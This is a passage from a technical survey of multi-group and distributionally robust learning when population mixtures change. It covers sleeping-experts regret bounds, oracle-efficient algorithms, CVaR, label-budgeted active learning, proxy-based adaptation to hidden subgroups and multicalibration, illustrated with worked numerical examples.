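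min{ N_c + 1, 1 + T^(1/3) V^(2/3) }

up to logarithms and approximation errors, where N_c is the number of rounds in which the distribution changes and V measures the total distance it moves. Matching lower bounds show that both rates are optimal.

The first term in the minimum is useful when changes are rare. If the distribution jumps once, by a distance of 1, in a million rounds, N_c + 1 is 2 while the second expression is about 100. A drift of the same total size spread over all the rounds is much harder to follow, because no long stretch of data comes from one distribution. The theorem replaces convexity with the assumption that training always finds a nearly optimal network for its data. If each fit falls short of the optimum by ε, this adds order Tε to the regret, so the rate holds only if ε shrinks fast enough as T grows.

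## Low regret in every group when labels arrive afterwards

A learner that sees an input's group before predicting does not need to estimate the mixture. For example, a clinic may know each patient's age and district on arrival and learn the diagnosis after its prediction. It can then work out which hypothesis (a candidate predictor from a fixed class) suits each group. The goal is low group regret in every group at once, measured against the best hypothesis for each group.

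### One expert for each group and hypothesis

Blum and Lykouris (2019), in *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts*, build on an older model of online learning in which some experts are unavailable, or asleep, in some rounds. They create one expert for each pair of a group g and a hypothesis f, so k groups and M hypotheses give kM experts. Each expert predicts as its f does, but is awake only when the current input belongs to its g.

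Several algorithms can weight these experts. A simple one gives each pair an initial weight of 1/(kM) and repeats four steps.

1. Look up the groups of the new input. The pairs for those groups are awake.
2. Pick an awake pair at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and predict as its hypothesis does.
3. When the label arrives, compute the loss ℓ_t(f) of every awake pair, and the average L_t of these losses under the probabilities from step 2.
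4. Multiply the weight of each awake pair by 1 + η(L_t − ℓ_t(f)), where η is a small step size. Leave all other weights unchanged.

In the earlier example with 500 rounds of A followed by 500 rounds of B, a learner that always used f_1 made 125 more mistakes on B than f_2 would have. With sleeping experts, the rounds of A change only the weights of (A, f_1) and (A, f_2), so the learner starts on B with equal weights. At η = 0.05, it makes about 14 more mistakes on B than f_2. If A returns later, the learner resumes with the weights it had at the end of round 500.

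The general bound follows from the fact that the total weight never changes. Since L_t is the weighted average loss of the awake pairs, the increases and decreases in step 4 cancel, so no pair's weight can exceed 1. The weight of (g, f) starts at 1/(kM) and changes only in the T_g rounds that belong to g. Taking logarithms and using ln(1 + z) ≥ z − z² for z ≥ −1/2 gives

Σ_{t in g} (L_t − ℓ_t(f)) ≤ ln(kM)/η + ηT_g.

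L_t is the learner's expected loss. With η = √(ln(kM)/T_g), the expected group regret is at most 2√(T_g ln(kM)), the rate that Blum and Lykouris obtain. The proof holds even if an adversary chooses all the inputs, groups and labels, provided it fixes each label before the learner's random pick.

The best η depends on T_g, which varies between groups. The learner can use a separate η_g for each group if it also multiplies the probabilities in step 2 by η_g, which keeps the total weight constant. The learner usually doesn't know T_g in advance, but *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (Sun, Chzhen and colleagues, 2026) describes strategies that adapt to it. Up to a constant factor, these only add ln ln T to ln(kM).

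### A bound that does not depend on V_T

If every input belongs to exactly one group, the T_g sum to T, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Σ_g √(T_g log(kM)) ≤ √(kT log(kM)).

For each group, the learner's total loss exceeds that of the best hypothesis by at most this order. For T = 10,000, k = 4 and M = 1,000, with constants set to one, the bound is √(40,000 × 8.29), or about 576, which is 0.058 per round.

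This holds for every sequence of mixtures, including one in which a coin toss picks the group in each round. It also bounds the expected dynamic regret when each group's distribution stays fixed, because using the best hypothesis for each group then has an expected loss of Σ_g λ_{t,g} min_f R_g(f) in round t. This is at most min_f R_{λ_t}(f), the expected loss of the best single hypothesis for that round's mixture.

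The lower bound of order T^(2/3)V_T^(1/3) from the previous section does not apply here because it concerns label shift, where seeing the group before predicting would reveal the label.

The regret bound now depends on the number of groups instead of V_T. For the same T and M, the labelled algorithm of Baby and colleagues has a bound of about 730 when V_T = 1 and about 2,400 when V_T = 100, while the group bound stays at 576 with four groups. With 100 groups, the group bound rises to about 3,400. The guarantee is also weaker for rare groups. With four groups, the bound per round is 0.04 for a group that appears 5,000 times and 0.29 for one that appears 100 times.

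Regret in each group is still measured against one fixed hypothesis. If the labelling rule in A reverses halfway through, that hypothesis may do badly, and so may a learner with low group regret. One remedy is to add groups defined by time, such as patients from A in March. Splitting four groups by twelve months adds 48 groups and raises the logarithm in the bound only from 8.3 to 10.9. But each new group has only about 208 rounds, so its bound is 0.23 per round.

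### When groups overlap

If the groups were disjoint, a learner could run a separate algorithm for each one, as *Oracle Efficient Algorithms for Groupwise Regret* (Acharya, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, 2023) points out. But an older patient from the northern district belongs to two groups, and their algorithms may disagree. Sleeping experts handle overlapping groups without modification, because the proof does not require the groups to be disjoint.

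A learner can have low regret on two groups even when their best hypotheses disagree about the patients they share. It could use each group's best hypothesis for the patients only in that group, and use whichever of the two has the lower loss on the shared patients for those patients. Each group's loss would then be no higher than under its own best hypothesis. It may be lower, which makes the group's regret negative.

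The bound on total loss no longer follows, because the T_g can now sum to more than T. Adding a group that contains everybody restores a bound against the best single hypothesis.

Another option is to split the population into cells with identical group memberships and learn separately in each cell. Ten yes/no attributes give 1,024 cells, and for T = 10,000 and M = 1,000, the separate learners have a total bound of 0.84 per round, which is almost useless. Sleeping experts can instead use 20 groups, one for each value of each attribute. If each group contains half the patients, its bound is 0.045 per round. Sun and colleagues prove that splitting into cells has a similar weakness when the training sample is fixed.

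However, the 20 groups provide less protection than the 1,024 cells. Suppose the label is 1 for older patients in the north and younger patients in the south, and 0 for everyone else, with all four combinations equally common. The only hypotheses are "always 0" and "always 1". Each is wrong half the time on older patients, younger patients, the north and the south, so a learner that tosses coins has no expected regret on any of these groups. But "always 1" makes no mistakes on older patients in the north, while the learner is wrong on about half of them. Low regret on intersections requires listing them as groups too.

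Blum and Lykouris also show that overlapping groups can make some goals unattainable, such as keeping the average of the false negative and false positive rates low in every group, even when good predictors exist for each group separately. Suppose 10% of A and 10% of B are the same people, who all look alike, and half of them are positive. Everyone else in A is negative, and everyone else in B is positive. Predicting "positive" for the shared people gives an average error rate of 2.6% in A and 50% in B, and predicting "negative" gives the reverse. Deciding by a fair coin flip gives about 26% in both.

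The groups conflict because the same mistake carries a different weight in each. Only 5% of A is positive, so a false negative there affects the average 19 times as much as a false positive, and in B the opposite is true. Under ordinary average loss, a mistake counts equally in every group that contains the person, so this conflict does not arise.

### Too many pairs to list

The number of pairs affects regret only through its logarithm, but the algorithm has to store and update a weight for each one. For linear models there are infinitely many hypotheses. Acharya and colleagues avoid listing them by running one ordinary online learner per group, updating it only on that group's rounds, and treating the k learners as the experts. If the learner for group g has regret α_g by itself, the combined regret on g is at most

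α_g + O(√(T_g log k)).

With constants set to one, this regret bound is about 190 for a group with 2,500 rounds, k = 4 and M = 1,000, compared with 144 for listing all pairs. The extra regret is modest, and the method works for any class that has an efficient online learner.

Acharya and colleagues tested the method with linear regression on medical costs and on incomes from census data, using overlapping groups. On both, it had consistently lower group regret than one online regression for the whole population. For medical costs, regret in the age and sex groups became increasingly negative. The groups also included smokers and non-smokers, so the learner could combine several linear models within an age group, while the comparator used only one. A single regression with interaction terms might capture some of the same gain.

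Their method still lists every group, which is impossible for large collections. If each group specifies "yes", "no" or "either" for each of 30 attributes, there are about 2 × 10^14 groups. The regret bound remains small, since with 1,000 hypotheses the logarithm of the number of hypothesis-group pairs is only 40, and a group with 2,500 rounds has a bound of 0.13 per round. But no computer can update that many weights after every patient.

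The usual way to avoid this is to use an ERM oracle, a subroutine that takes weighted examples and returns the function in a class that fits them best. Theorists count each call as one step. Exact minimisation can be intractable, but methods such as stochastic gradient descent often seem to do well in practice. An algorithm is oracle-efficient if it needs only a polynomial number of calls and never lists all the functions in the class.

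Oracle-efficient algorithms need some restriction on the inputs. Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, cites a 2016 theorem of Hazan and Koren that no algorithm with such an oracle can achieve vanishing regret against an unrestricted adversary in time much less than the square root of the number of experts. For the 2 × 10^17 pairs in the example, that is about 450 million steps.

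Deng, Hsu and Liu (2024), in *Group-wise oracle-efficient algorithms for online multi-group learning*, use an oracle that searches jointly over groups and hypotheses. Each round of their main algorithm has two steps.

1. Add random artificial examples to the history and ask the oracle for the pair (g, f) against which the learner's past regret is highest. Repeat with new artificial examples to obtain a sample of such pairs.
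2. Choose the probability of predicting label 1 that minimises the learner's average regret against the sampled pairs on the current input, assuming the worse of the two labels.

The second step uses an argument from Lee, Noarov and colleagues (2022), in *Online Minimax Multiobjective Optimization*. If the learner knew the probability of each label, it could choose the prediction with the lower expected loss. No hypothesis would do better on that input, so no pair's regret would increase in expectation. By the minimax theorem, for any fixed weighting of the pairs, some random prediction made without this knowledge does equally well. Lee and colleagues use exponential weights on a full list of pairs to get regret of at most 4√(T ln(kM)). Deng and colleagues replace the list with the oracle's sample. The artificial examples play the same role as the noise in follow-the-perturbed-leader.

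They restrict the inputs by requiring smoothness. In each round the adversary may choose a new input distribution, but no input may be more than 1/σ times as likely as under a known base distribution. The labels may be adversarial. If the hypotheses and the groups both have VC dimension at most d (treating each group as a classifier that indicates membership), the expected regret on every group is of order

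√(dT log T / σ)

when the oracle is exact. Unlike the bound for listed pairs, this one depends on T instead of T_g. Deng and colleagues recover a dependence on T_g for finite classes if the adversary must announce all N possible inputs in advance. When N is fixed, the regret is of order √T_g. Whether an oracle-efficient algorithm can have regret that grows more slowly than T_g for infinite classes is an open question.

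### Learning from a fixed sample

In multi-group learning, the learner gets n independent examples from one distribution and must produce a single predictor that competes, on every group, with the best hypothesis for that group. A standard method treats the examples as a stream, runs sleeping experts on them and averages the resulting predictors. On a group g that makes up a share p_g of the population, the averaged predictor's excess risk is of order √(log(kM)/(n p_g)), up to a log log n term. This method again lists every pair of group and hypothesis.

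Okoroafor removes the list. Let d_G and d_H be the VC dimensions of the groups and the hypotheses. With an oracle over pairs, his algorithm needs order

(d_G + d_H)/ε²

examples, up to logarithmic factors, to ensure that p_g times the excess risk is at most ε for every group. With both dimensions equal to 10 and ε = 0.05, that is 8,000 examples. The oracle-based method of Deng and colleagues for independent data has regret of order T^(2/3), which corresponds to (d_G + d_H)/ε³, or 160,000 examples.

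The improvement comes from randomising the oracle's choices by adding Gaussian noise to past observations instead of generating artificial inputs. The algorithm therefore needs no data beyond the training sample. The proof relies on two other recent results, including a high-probability regret bound from a separate manuscript by Okoroafor.

Weighting by p_g makes the guarantee weak for small groups. At ε = 0.05, a group with a 10% share can have an excess risk of 50%. Reducing this to 5% requires ε = 0.005 and therefore 800,000 examples. For finite classes, methods that list all pairs need a number of examples proportional to 1/p_g instead of 1/p_g². Okoroafor leaves open whether an oracle-based method can match this.

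He also proves a matching lower bound for learners with unlimited computing power. It requires that the groups include the whole population and the complement of every group, and that the class contain some hypothesis f and its opposite. The groups then make learning harder because, for any group g, the learner must do nearly as well as f on g and nearly as well as the opposite of f elsewhere, so it must learn which group separates the labels. Without such conditions the bound can fail. For example, if the class has only one hypothesis, the learner can return it without any data. The bound's explicit constant is so small that, at ε = 0.001 and with both dimensions equal to 10, the theorem only proves that a learner needs about two examples. It therefore shows how the required sample size grows but is little help in estimating that size.

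The oracle over pairs is a strong requirement. Okoroafor shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always build it from one oracle for groups and another for hypotheses. Improving the group and the hypothesis in turn can get stuck at a pair that can't be improved by changing only one of them. A learner might still succeed without solving the joint problem, and he shows that it does when each input belongs to at most m groups and the learner can list them. The group shares then sum to at most m, so at most m/ε groups have a share of ε or more. The learner finds these groups, trains one hypothesis for each and combines the hypotheses with sleeping experts. This takes order (d_H + log m)/ε² examples. With ten yes/no attributes and all their intersections as groups, m is 1,024, so d_H = 10 and ε = 0.05 give about 6,800 examples, ignoring the constant factor.

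If the input determines the label and every group has a hypothesis that is always right on it, the same approach needs only order (d_H + log m)/ε examples, or about 340. Sun and colleagues obtain fast rates under weaker conditions, for finite classes with all pairs listed. Write r_t for the learner's loss minus that of the group's best hypothesis in round t, and R for the sum of r_t over the group's rounds. Some sleeping-experts algorithms guarantee that R is at most of order √(log(kM) Σ r_t²). If the average of r_t² is at most c times the average of r_t, then

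R ≤ √(c · log(kM) · R), and so R ≤ c · log(kM),

ignoring constants and sampling error. The excess risk then shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n. For 4,000 pairs and a group with 1,000 examples, this reduces the bound from about 9% to 0.8% when c = 1.

For classification, the condition holds if the class contains the best possible classifier for the group and the probability of label 1 always differs from 1/2 by at least a fixed amount. It also holds if the group's best hypothesis beats every other hypothesis by a fixed margin in each part of the group whose members belong to exactly the same groups. A margin over the group as a whole is not enough, and Sun and colleagues give cases with such a margin where every learner has the slow rate. Their algorithm does not need to know which groups satisfy the condition, and the others keep the slow rate.

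### Which guarantees allow the mixture to change

| Result | Inputs | Labels | Access to the classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blum and Lykouris | Any sequence | Adversarial | Lists all pairs |
| Acharya and colleagues | Any sequence | Adversarial | Lists groups, one learner for each |
| Deng and colleagues, smooth inputs | Distribution may change, within a factor 1/σ of a known one | Adversarial | Oracle over pairs |
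| Deng and colleagues, inputs known in advance | Any sequence from the announced set | Adversarial | Oracle over pairs, finite classes |
| Okoroafor, online version | Independent, one distribution | Adversarial | Oracle over pairs |
| Okoroafor, fixed sample | Independent, one distribution | Drawn with the inputs | Oracle over pairs, or one for hypotheses if the learner can list each input's groups |
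| Sun and colleagues | Independent, one distribution | Drawn with the inputs | Lists all pairs |

Okoroafor's online bound is of order √(T(d_G + d_H)), up to logarithmic factors. It allows the labelling rule to change but not the mixture, because a new mixture usually changes the input distribution.

The smoothness condition of Deng and colleagues is a much better fit. Suppose the stream is a changing mixture of a few fixed populations, such as hospitals, while the groups that need low regret form a rich class. If the base distribution is the pooled training inputs, the bound on density ratios from the previous section implies that σ is at least the smallest hospital's training share. With four equally represented hospitals, σ is at least 1/4, however fast the mixture changes.

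With constants set to one, d = 10 and a million rounds, the bound is then about 23,500 mistakes, or 0.024 per round. It is informative only for groups that appear in more than 2.4% of the rounds. The learner also needs a large supply of unlabelled inputs from the pool, because it generates new artificial examples in every round.

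## When group membership is hidden or labels are scarce

Sleeping-experts algorithms require the group of every input and, afterwards, its label. Many services have neither. The operator of a speech recogniser rarely knows its users' dialects, and has to pay someone to transcribe recordings before it can check the output. A developer who lacks group labels can still protect every subpopulation above a chosen size, and a learner can choose which inputs to have labelled when labels are scarce.

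### The worst subpopulation of a given size

Suppose the developer knows only that every group makes up at least a share α of the population. A safe guarantee then has to cover every subpopulation of that size. The worst one consists of the examples with the highest losses, so its average loss is the average over the worst α-fraction of the data, as *Just Train Twice* (2021) notes. This quantity is the conditional value at risk (CVaR). *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) states it in the form due to Rockafellar and Uryasev:

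CVaR_α(f) = min_t { t + (1/α) · E[(ℓ(f(x), y) − t)₊] },

where (z)₊ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. It bounds the risk of every group with a share λ_g of at least α, because for any threshold t,

R_g(f) ≤ t + E[(ℓ − t)₊ | g] ≤ t + E[(ℓ − t)₊]/λ_g ≤ t + (1/α) · E[(ℓ − t)₊].

By the same argument, CVaR also bounds the risk on any new mixture in which no group's share has grown by more than a factor of 1/α.

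To train with CVaR, the learner treats t as one more parameter and repeats three steps.

1. Compute the loss of every example in a batch.
2. Set t so that a share α of the losses lie above it.
3. Update the predictor to reduce the average loss of those examples.

If the loss is convex in the predictor's parameters, the joint problem is also convex. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) gives a convex procedure of this general kind, with finite-sample guarantees for the worst-off subpopulation.

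Estimating CVaR takes about 1/α times as many examples as estimating an average to the same precision, and *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* proves that this factor is unavoidable in the worst case.

### Whether this much caution is useful

In the running example, f_1 has an overall error of 7.5% when A supplies 90% of the data. A subpopulation of 10% can contain all of f_1's mistakes, so CVaR at α = 10% is 75%. This is a correct upper bound on the error in group B, but it is far too high, since B's actual error is 30%. The bound is computed for a hypothetical group made up mostly of people f_1 gets wrong, and 60% of those mistakes are in A.

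Training on this quantity would not help B either. For classification error, CVaR is the overall error divided by α, up to a maximum of 100%. f_1 therefore has a lower CVaR than f_3, whose overall error is 12%, whereas group DRO with known groups selects f_3. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) proves a similar equivalence between worst-case and ordinary error for sets of distributions defined by f-divergences, a family of distance measures. In practice, learners train on losses such as cross-entropy, which vary more finely between examples, so minimising the worst-case loss and minimising the average loss can produce different predictors.

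CVaR works best when everyone in a group suffers the same loss. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) give an example that comes close to this in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. In a simplified version, 90% of people have the value −1 and 10% have the value 1. The learner must choose one number θ, and each person's loss is the distance between θ and their value. ERM chooses −1, which leaves the minority with a loss of 2. CVaR at α = 10% chooses 0, as group DRO would, which gives everyone a loss of 1 but raises the average loss from 0.2 to 1.

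Noisy labels are a more serious problem. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, a perfect predictor has a measured error of 10% in every group, but its CVaR at α = 10% is 100%. One remedy, used in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024), is to average out the noise first by taking the CVaR of the expected loss given chosen attributes Z. The developer has to estimate this expected loss. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) distinguishes this CVaR from the CVaR of the raw losses, which mixes variation between people with randomness in their outcomes.

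If Z is the group itself, the new measure gives f_1 the correct 30%. But suppose the developer records only each person's district, and all of B lives in a district that contains 20% of the population. Half of that district's residents belong to A, so the measure returns the district's average error, 17.5%. The measure is less conservative because it covers only subpopulations that Z can describe, and district alone cannot separate B from the members of A who live there.

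Outliers cause similar trouble. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, found that distributionally robust training performed relatively poorly on large real datasets and was very unstable, partly because of outliers. Their method sets aside the small share of examples with the highest losses before looking for the worst subpopulation, which improved both performance and stability. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) argues that the algorithm has no convergence guarantee and can fail even at robustly estimating a mean. A more basic difficulty is that losses alone do not show whether an example is corrupt or comes from a group on which the model does poorly. The mistakes of f_1 on B make up only 3% of the data, so a filter that removes 3% could remove every one of them.

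*Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) notes that α has to be close to the smallest group's share, which makes a good setting harder to find. *Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups* (2024) points out that CVaR ignores low-loss data, so training can needlessly harm groups that were doing well. If some examples carry group labels, the developer can use them to choose α, or to reweight all the examples instead of discarding most of them. Even a small labelled sample seems worth collecting, because 100 people from B would show that B's error rate is near 30% rather than 75%.

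### When a badly served group leaves

So far the training mixture has been fixed. In many services, though, users who get poor results leave, and the developer retrains on those who stay. Hashimoto and colleagues model this with N_g(t), the expected number of users from group g in round t:

N_g(t+1) = N_g(t) · ν(R_g(f_t)) + b_g.

Here ν is the share of users who stay, and b_g is the number of new users. Because ν falls as users' risk rises, the mixture now depends on the predictor.

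In one of their examples, two groups have the values −1 and 1, the loss is the squared distance from the prediction, and a share e^(−R) of a group's users stays when the group's risk is R. If the groups are equally large, ERM predicts their average, 0, and 37% of each group stays. If one group is slightly larger, the average moves towards its value, so a larger share of its members stays. To first order around equal sizes, the larger group's surplus grows by a factor of 3/e, or about 10%, per round. The smaller group's share eventually falls towards zero, even though the two groups started out with identical treatment.

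A learner that minimises the worst-group risk keeps predicting 0 in this example. With equal numbers of new users, any surplus then shrinks to 37% of its size each round. Minimising CVaR has the same effect without group labels, as long as both groups' shares are at least α.

Hashimoto and colleagues use a slightly different worst case, taken over all distributions Q whose χ² divergence from the data distribution P is at most r. This divergence is the average of (Q/P − 1)² under P. They prove that r = (1/α − 1)² covers every group with a share of at least α. For α = 10%, this radius is 81, but r = 1/α − 1 = 9 is enough, because Q/P is at most 1/α when Q is one of the groups. For the classification errors of f_1, the radii 81 and 9 give bounds of 100% and 87%, compared with 75% for CVaR.

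Their guarantee extends over time if every group's risk stays low enough to keep the group's share above α. They acknowledge that this condition, which depends on how readily users leave, is hard to verify in practice.

They also tested the method on text autocompletion, using language models trained on tweets in African-American English and Standard-American English. Robust training raised median satisfaction in the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 70% to 85%, with a slight loss for the majority. The participants were online workers who retyped tweets in one dialect, whether or not they spoke it, and the researchers simulated the changing user numbers from survey answers. The results are therefore better evidence for the effect on satisfaction than for the predicted long-run shares. Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for decisions such as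 loans or admissions, where the worst subpopulation it finds may not match the groups that need protection.

### Choosing which labels to buy

An online learner may also be allowed only B labels over T rounds. *Active Online Learning with Hidden Shifting Domains* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem for linear regression. The inputs come from several domains, in any order. Domain u supplies T_u inputs, which lie in a subspace of dimension d_u. The learner knows neither the domains nor their sizes.

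The central assumption is realisability, meaning that one function f* in the learner's class gives the expected label in every domain. The algorithm, QuFUR (Query in the Face of Uncertainty for Regression), repeats three steps.

1. Fit a regularised linear regression to the labels bought so far, and predict the label of the new input x.
2. Compute the uncertainty Δ = xᵀM⁻¹x, capped at 1, where M is the sum of zzᵀ over all labelled inputs z, plus a multiple of the identity matrix.
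3. Buy the label of x with probability min(1, cΔ), where c controls how freely the learner spends its budget.

The full algorithm also scales Δ by the noise level. After n labels for unit-length inputs in the same direction as x, the uncertainty is about 1/n. If a new topic brings unfamiliar words, the uncertainty jumps back towards 1, so the learner requests more labels without having to detect the change of domain.

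A rough calculation gives the regret. After n labels in domain u, the typical uncertainty is about d_u/n, so n grows by about c·d_u/n per round. Over T_u rounds, this adds up to about √(c·d_u·T_u) labels. The regret is roughly the sum of the uncertainties, or √(d_u·T_u/c). Adding up the domains and choosing c to spend the budget gives a regret of order

(Σ_u √(d_u T_u))² / B,

which Chen and colleagues prove up to logarithmic factors for budgets that are not too large. They define regret as the total squared difference between the predictions and f*(x_t). Since f* is optimal in every domain, this covers static, group and dynamic regret at once, and V_T does not appear.

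A simpler learner requests every label with the same probability, B/T. Its regret is of order dT/B, where d is the dimension of the whole input space, and this is the best possible rate without domain structure. For example, suppose d = 100, and one domain has dimension 100 and lasts 100 rounds while the other has dimension 1 and lasts 9,900. QuFUR's bound is then about 39,800/B, compared with 1,000,000/B for the simpler learner. With 200 labels, roughly the largest budget for which QuFUR's formula holds, the bounds are 199 and 5,000.

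This comparison exaggerates QuFUR's advantage. The first, harder domain lasts only 100 rounds, so even always predicting zero there would add at most 100 to the regret. The difference can be real if both domains last 100 times as long and the learner has 20,000 labels. The two bounds are again about 199 and 5,000, but uniform querying labels only about 200 of the 10,000 inputs in the harder domain, while QuFUR labels nearly all of them.

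No algorithm can improve on QuFUR's rate by more than logarithmic factors for a wide range of domain sizes and budgets. The lower bound requires that B be at least Σ_u d_u and that this sum be at most d, so the two-domain example needs d = 101 to qualify. The logarithmic factors matter at small budgets because the version that adapts to a fixed budget runs copies with different values of c and divides the labels among them. For T = 10,000 there are about 40 copies, so a budget of 200 leaves each with only five labels.

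Realisability is harder to relax. The earlier example of a word that is an insult in one community and a greeting in the other shows why. After many labels from the first community, the learner's uncertainty about the word is low, so it rarely requests a label when the second community arrives and may take a long time to detect its mistakes. The uncertainty Δ depends only on which inputs have labels, not on whether the predictions were right.

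Chen and colleagues compared QuFUR with requesting labels at a uniform rate and with using the whole label budget at the start. They used synthetic data, product reviews, rotated digits and school portraits from different decades. QuFUR had the lowest loss for the same number of labels on all four, including the two classification tasks, which the theorem does not cover. They chose domains of very different lengths for the main tests because the theory predicts that QuFUR saves the most labels there. They checked realisability on the digits by confirming that one linear classifier could fit all the training images. With only 875 images, this is weak evidence that one classifier would also predict well in every domain.

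### Hidden groups with a visible proxy

Even if a patient's group isn't recorded, another variable may be related to it. Suppose 90% of group A and 20% of group B live in the north of a city. The district then works like the noisy detector used earlier to estimate mixtures, except that nobody can measure its error rates directly.

*Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) shows how to recover these rates. The training data contain the input, the label, a proxy such as the district, and a concept such as a physician's summary. Within each group, the input must affect the label only through the concept, and the proxy must be independent of everything else. At the new site, the learner needs only unlabelled inputs.

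The method starts with patients who share a concept value. Let J be the matrix of joint probabilities of input and district, and let J_y contain the same probabilities restricted to patients with label y. Each hidden group contributes to both matrices in the same pattern, but its contribution to J_y is multiplied by its own label rate. The eigenvalues of J⁻¹J_y are therefore the groups' label rates, and the learner can use the eigenvectors to recover how often members of each group live in each district. It can then estimate the groups' new shares and correct its predictions much as if it had seen the groups in training. It never learns which group is which, but it doesn't need to, because the correction sums over all groups.

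This requires that the number of groups is finite, that the proxy can distinguish them, and that their label rates differ for the same concept. Every group at the new site must also occur in training. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues note that these assumptions are typically untestable because the groups are hidden.

In a simulation, one subgroup's share rose from 10% to 90%, and the original model's probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one fell from 95.6% to 68.6%. A neural-network version of the method raised this probability to 81.3%, while correcting for label shift left it almost unchanged at 68.5%. A model trained on labelled data from the new mixture reached 91.9%. A related method in *Scalable Out-of-distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (2024) trains one expert network per hidden group and, after a shift, changes only the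 weights that combine them.

*Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues, 2024) avoids recovering the groups. Suppose that, among patients with the same symptoms, 20% of those in group A and 55% of those in group B are ill. One clinic draws 80% of these patients from A, and another draws 20% from A.

| Clinic | Patients in the north | Patients who are ill |
|---|---|---|
| First | 76% | 27% |
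| Second | 34% | 48% |
| New | 55% | Unknown |

The learner looks for one number for the north and one for the south whose average, weighted by the share of patients from each district, matches the illness rate at both known clinics. The solution is 15% for the north and 65% for the south. At the new clinic, this gives 0.55 × 15% + 0.45 × 65% = 37.5%, which is correct for an even mixture of A and B. The two numbers are a simple case of what Tsai and colleagues call a bridge function. Their weighted average is right for every mixture of the two groups, although the numbers themselves are not the districts' illness rates, which change with the mixture.

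Avoiding the groups requires the new site to record the proxy too. It also requires either concepts at both sites or several training domains. Without concepts, there must be at least as many domains as hidden groups, and the domains must differ enough in their mixtures. If the hidden variable is continuous, no finite number of domains is enough in general.

Tsai and colleagues tested both versions on chest X-rays, using patient age as the proxy and creating the shift by resampling. With radiology reports as concepts, adaptation recovered much of the performance of a model trained at the new mixture. With two training domains and no concepts, adaptation failed. They suggest the domains may have been too few or too similar. The hidden shares in those domains were 10% and 20%, so reaching 90% would require weights of −7 and 8. In the clinic example, those weights would turn a standard error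 of one percentage point in each known illness rate into a standard error of more than ten points in the prediction.

A proxy may also fail to distinguish some groups. Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026), in *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, merge groups with the same proxy distribution into classes, and claim that sufficiently varied training domains still determine the correct predictor. But suppose a third group has the same symptoms and districts as B, and 80% of its members are ill. If it replaces B at the new clinic, the illness rate rises from 37.5% to 50%, while the unlabelled data look the same. The paper's formal conditions do not rule this out, because they restrict illness rates only in the training domains. The claim also requires that groups within a class have the same label rate, or at least that their relative shares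 stay fixed.

Their algorithm also acquires proxy values where its estimates are most uncertain, and uses a few labels from the new site. On five synthetic or partly synthetic datasets, it usually had a lower error than the method of Tsai and colleagues. On the first dataset, under the largest shift, its squared error was 0.40, compared with 1.09 for the earlier method. Because only the newer method had labels from the new site, the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from better use of the proxy.

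## Calibration and coverage under changing mixtures

The guarantees so far bound an average loss, but many decisions depend on a stated uncertainty, such as "a 14% chance of pneumonia" or "a stay of three to nine days, with 90% confidence". Such statements can become wrong when the mixture changes, even if the predictor and the distribution within each group stay the same.

### Calibration within every group

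A predictor f of probabilities is calibrated if the label is 1 for a share v of the inputs to which it gives probability v. Suppose this holds within every group, so that E[y | f(x) = v, g] = v for all g and v. Then for every mixture λ,

E_λ[y | f(x) = v] = Σ_g Pr_λ(g | f(x) = v) · E[y | f(x) = v, g]
= Σ_g Pr_λ(g | f(x) = v) · v = v.

A new mixture changes only the probabilities Pr_λ(g | f(x) = v), and these always sum to one.

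A predictor that is calibrated on the overall population can become miscalibrated when the mixture of groups changes. Suppose 10% of group A and 50% of group B are ill, and group A makes up 90% of patients. A predictor that gives everyone a 14% probability of illness is calibrated, because 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50% = 14%. If the shares reverse, 46% of patients are ill, but the predictor still gives 14%.

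Calibration within every group is sometimes impossible. If a word is an insult in one community and a greeting in another, its probability of being an insult must be 1 in the first and 0 in the second, so the predictor needs the community as an input. Under label shift the groups are the classes, so every example in a group has the same label. Only a perfect predictor is then calibrated in both groups, which is why a learner has to correct its probabilities after a label shift.

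### Multicalibration by repeated correction

If the groups are visible and disjoint, a developer can calibrate the predictor on each one separately. Multicalibration requires a predictor to be calibrated, up to a small error, on every group in a chosen collection, even if the groups overlap. A simple algorithm achieves this by repeating two steps.

1. Find a group g and a value v such that, among members of g who receive the prediction v, the average label differs from v by more than the tolerance.
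2. Shift the prediction for those people by the difference.

A correction for older patients may upset the calibration for northern ones, so the learner may have to correct the same group many times. The process still ends, because every correction lowers the mean squared error. If a correction applies to a share μ of the population and closes a gap of Δ between their average prediction and average outcome, the error falls by μΔ². If the error starts at 0.25 and each correction closes a gap of at least five percentage points for at least 1% of the population, the learner needs at most 0.25/(0.01 × 0.05²) = 10,000 corrections, ignoring sampling error.

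*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proves that for any collection of large groups, there is a multicalibrated predictor only slightly more complex than the description of the groups. The groups must be large because a learner can't reliably measure a calibration gap from only a few people.

### One predictor for averages in many populations

Suppose a health agency has labelled records from one survey and wants to estimate the share of ill people in many towns, where it has only unlabelled inputs. The usual method, propensity score reweighting, weights the survey records separately for each town. Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, link this problem to multicalibration. The agency can instead train one multicalibrated predictor on the survey and average its predictions over each town's inputs.

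To see why this works, let w(x) be the density of x in the town divided by its density in the survey. If both populations share a labelling rule, the error of the estimated average is

E_town[y − f(x)] = E_survey[w(x) · (y − f(x))].

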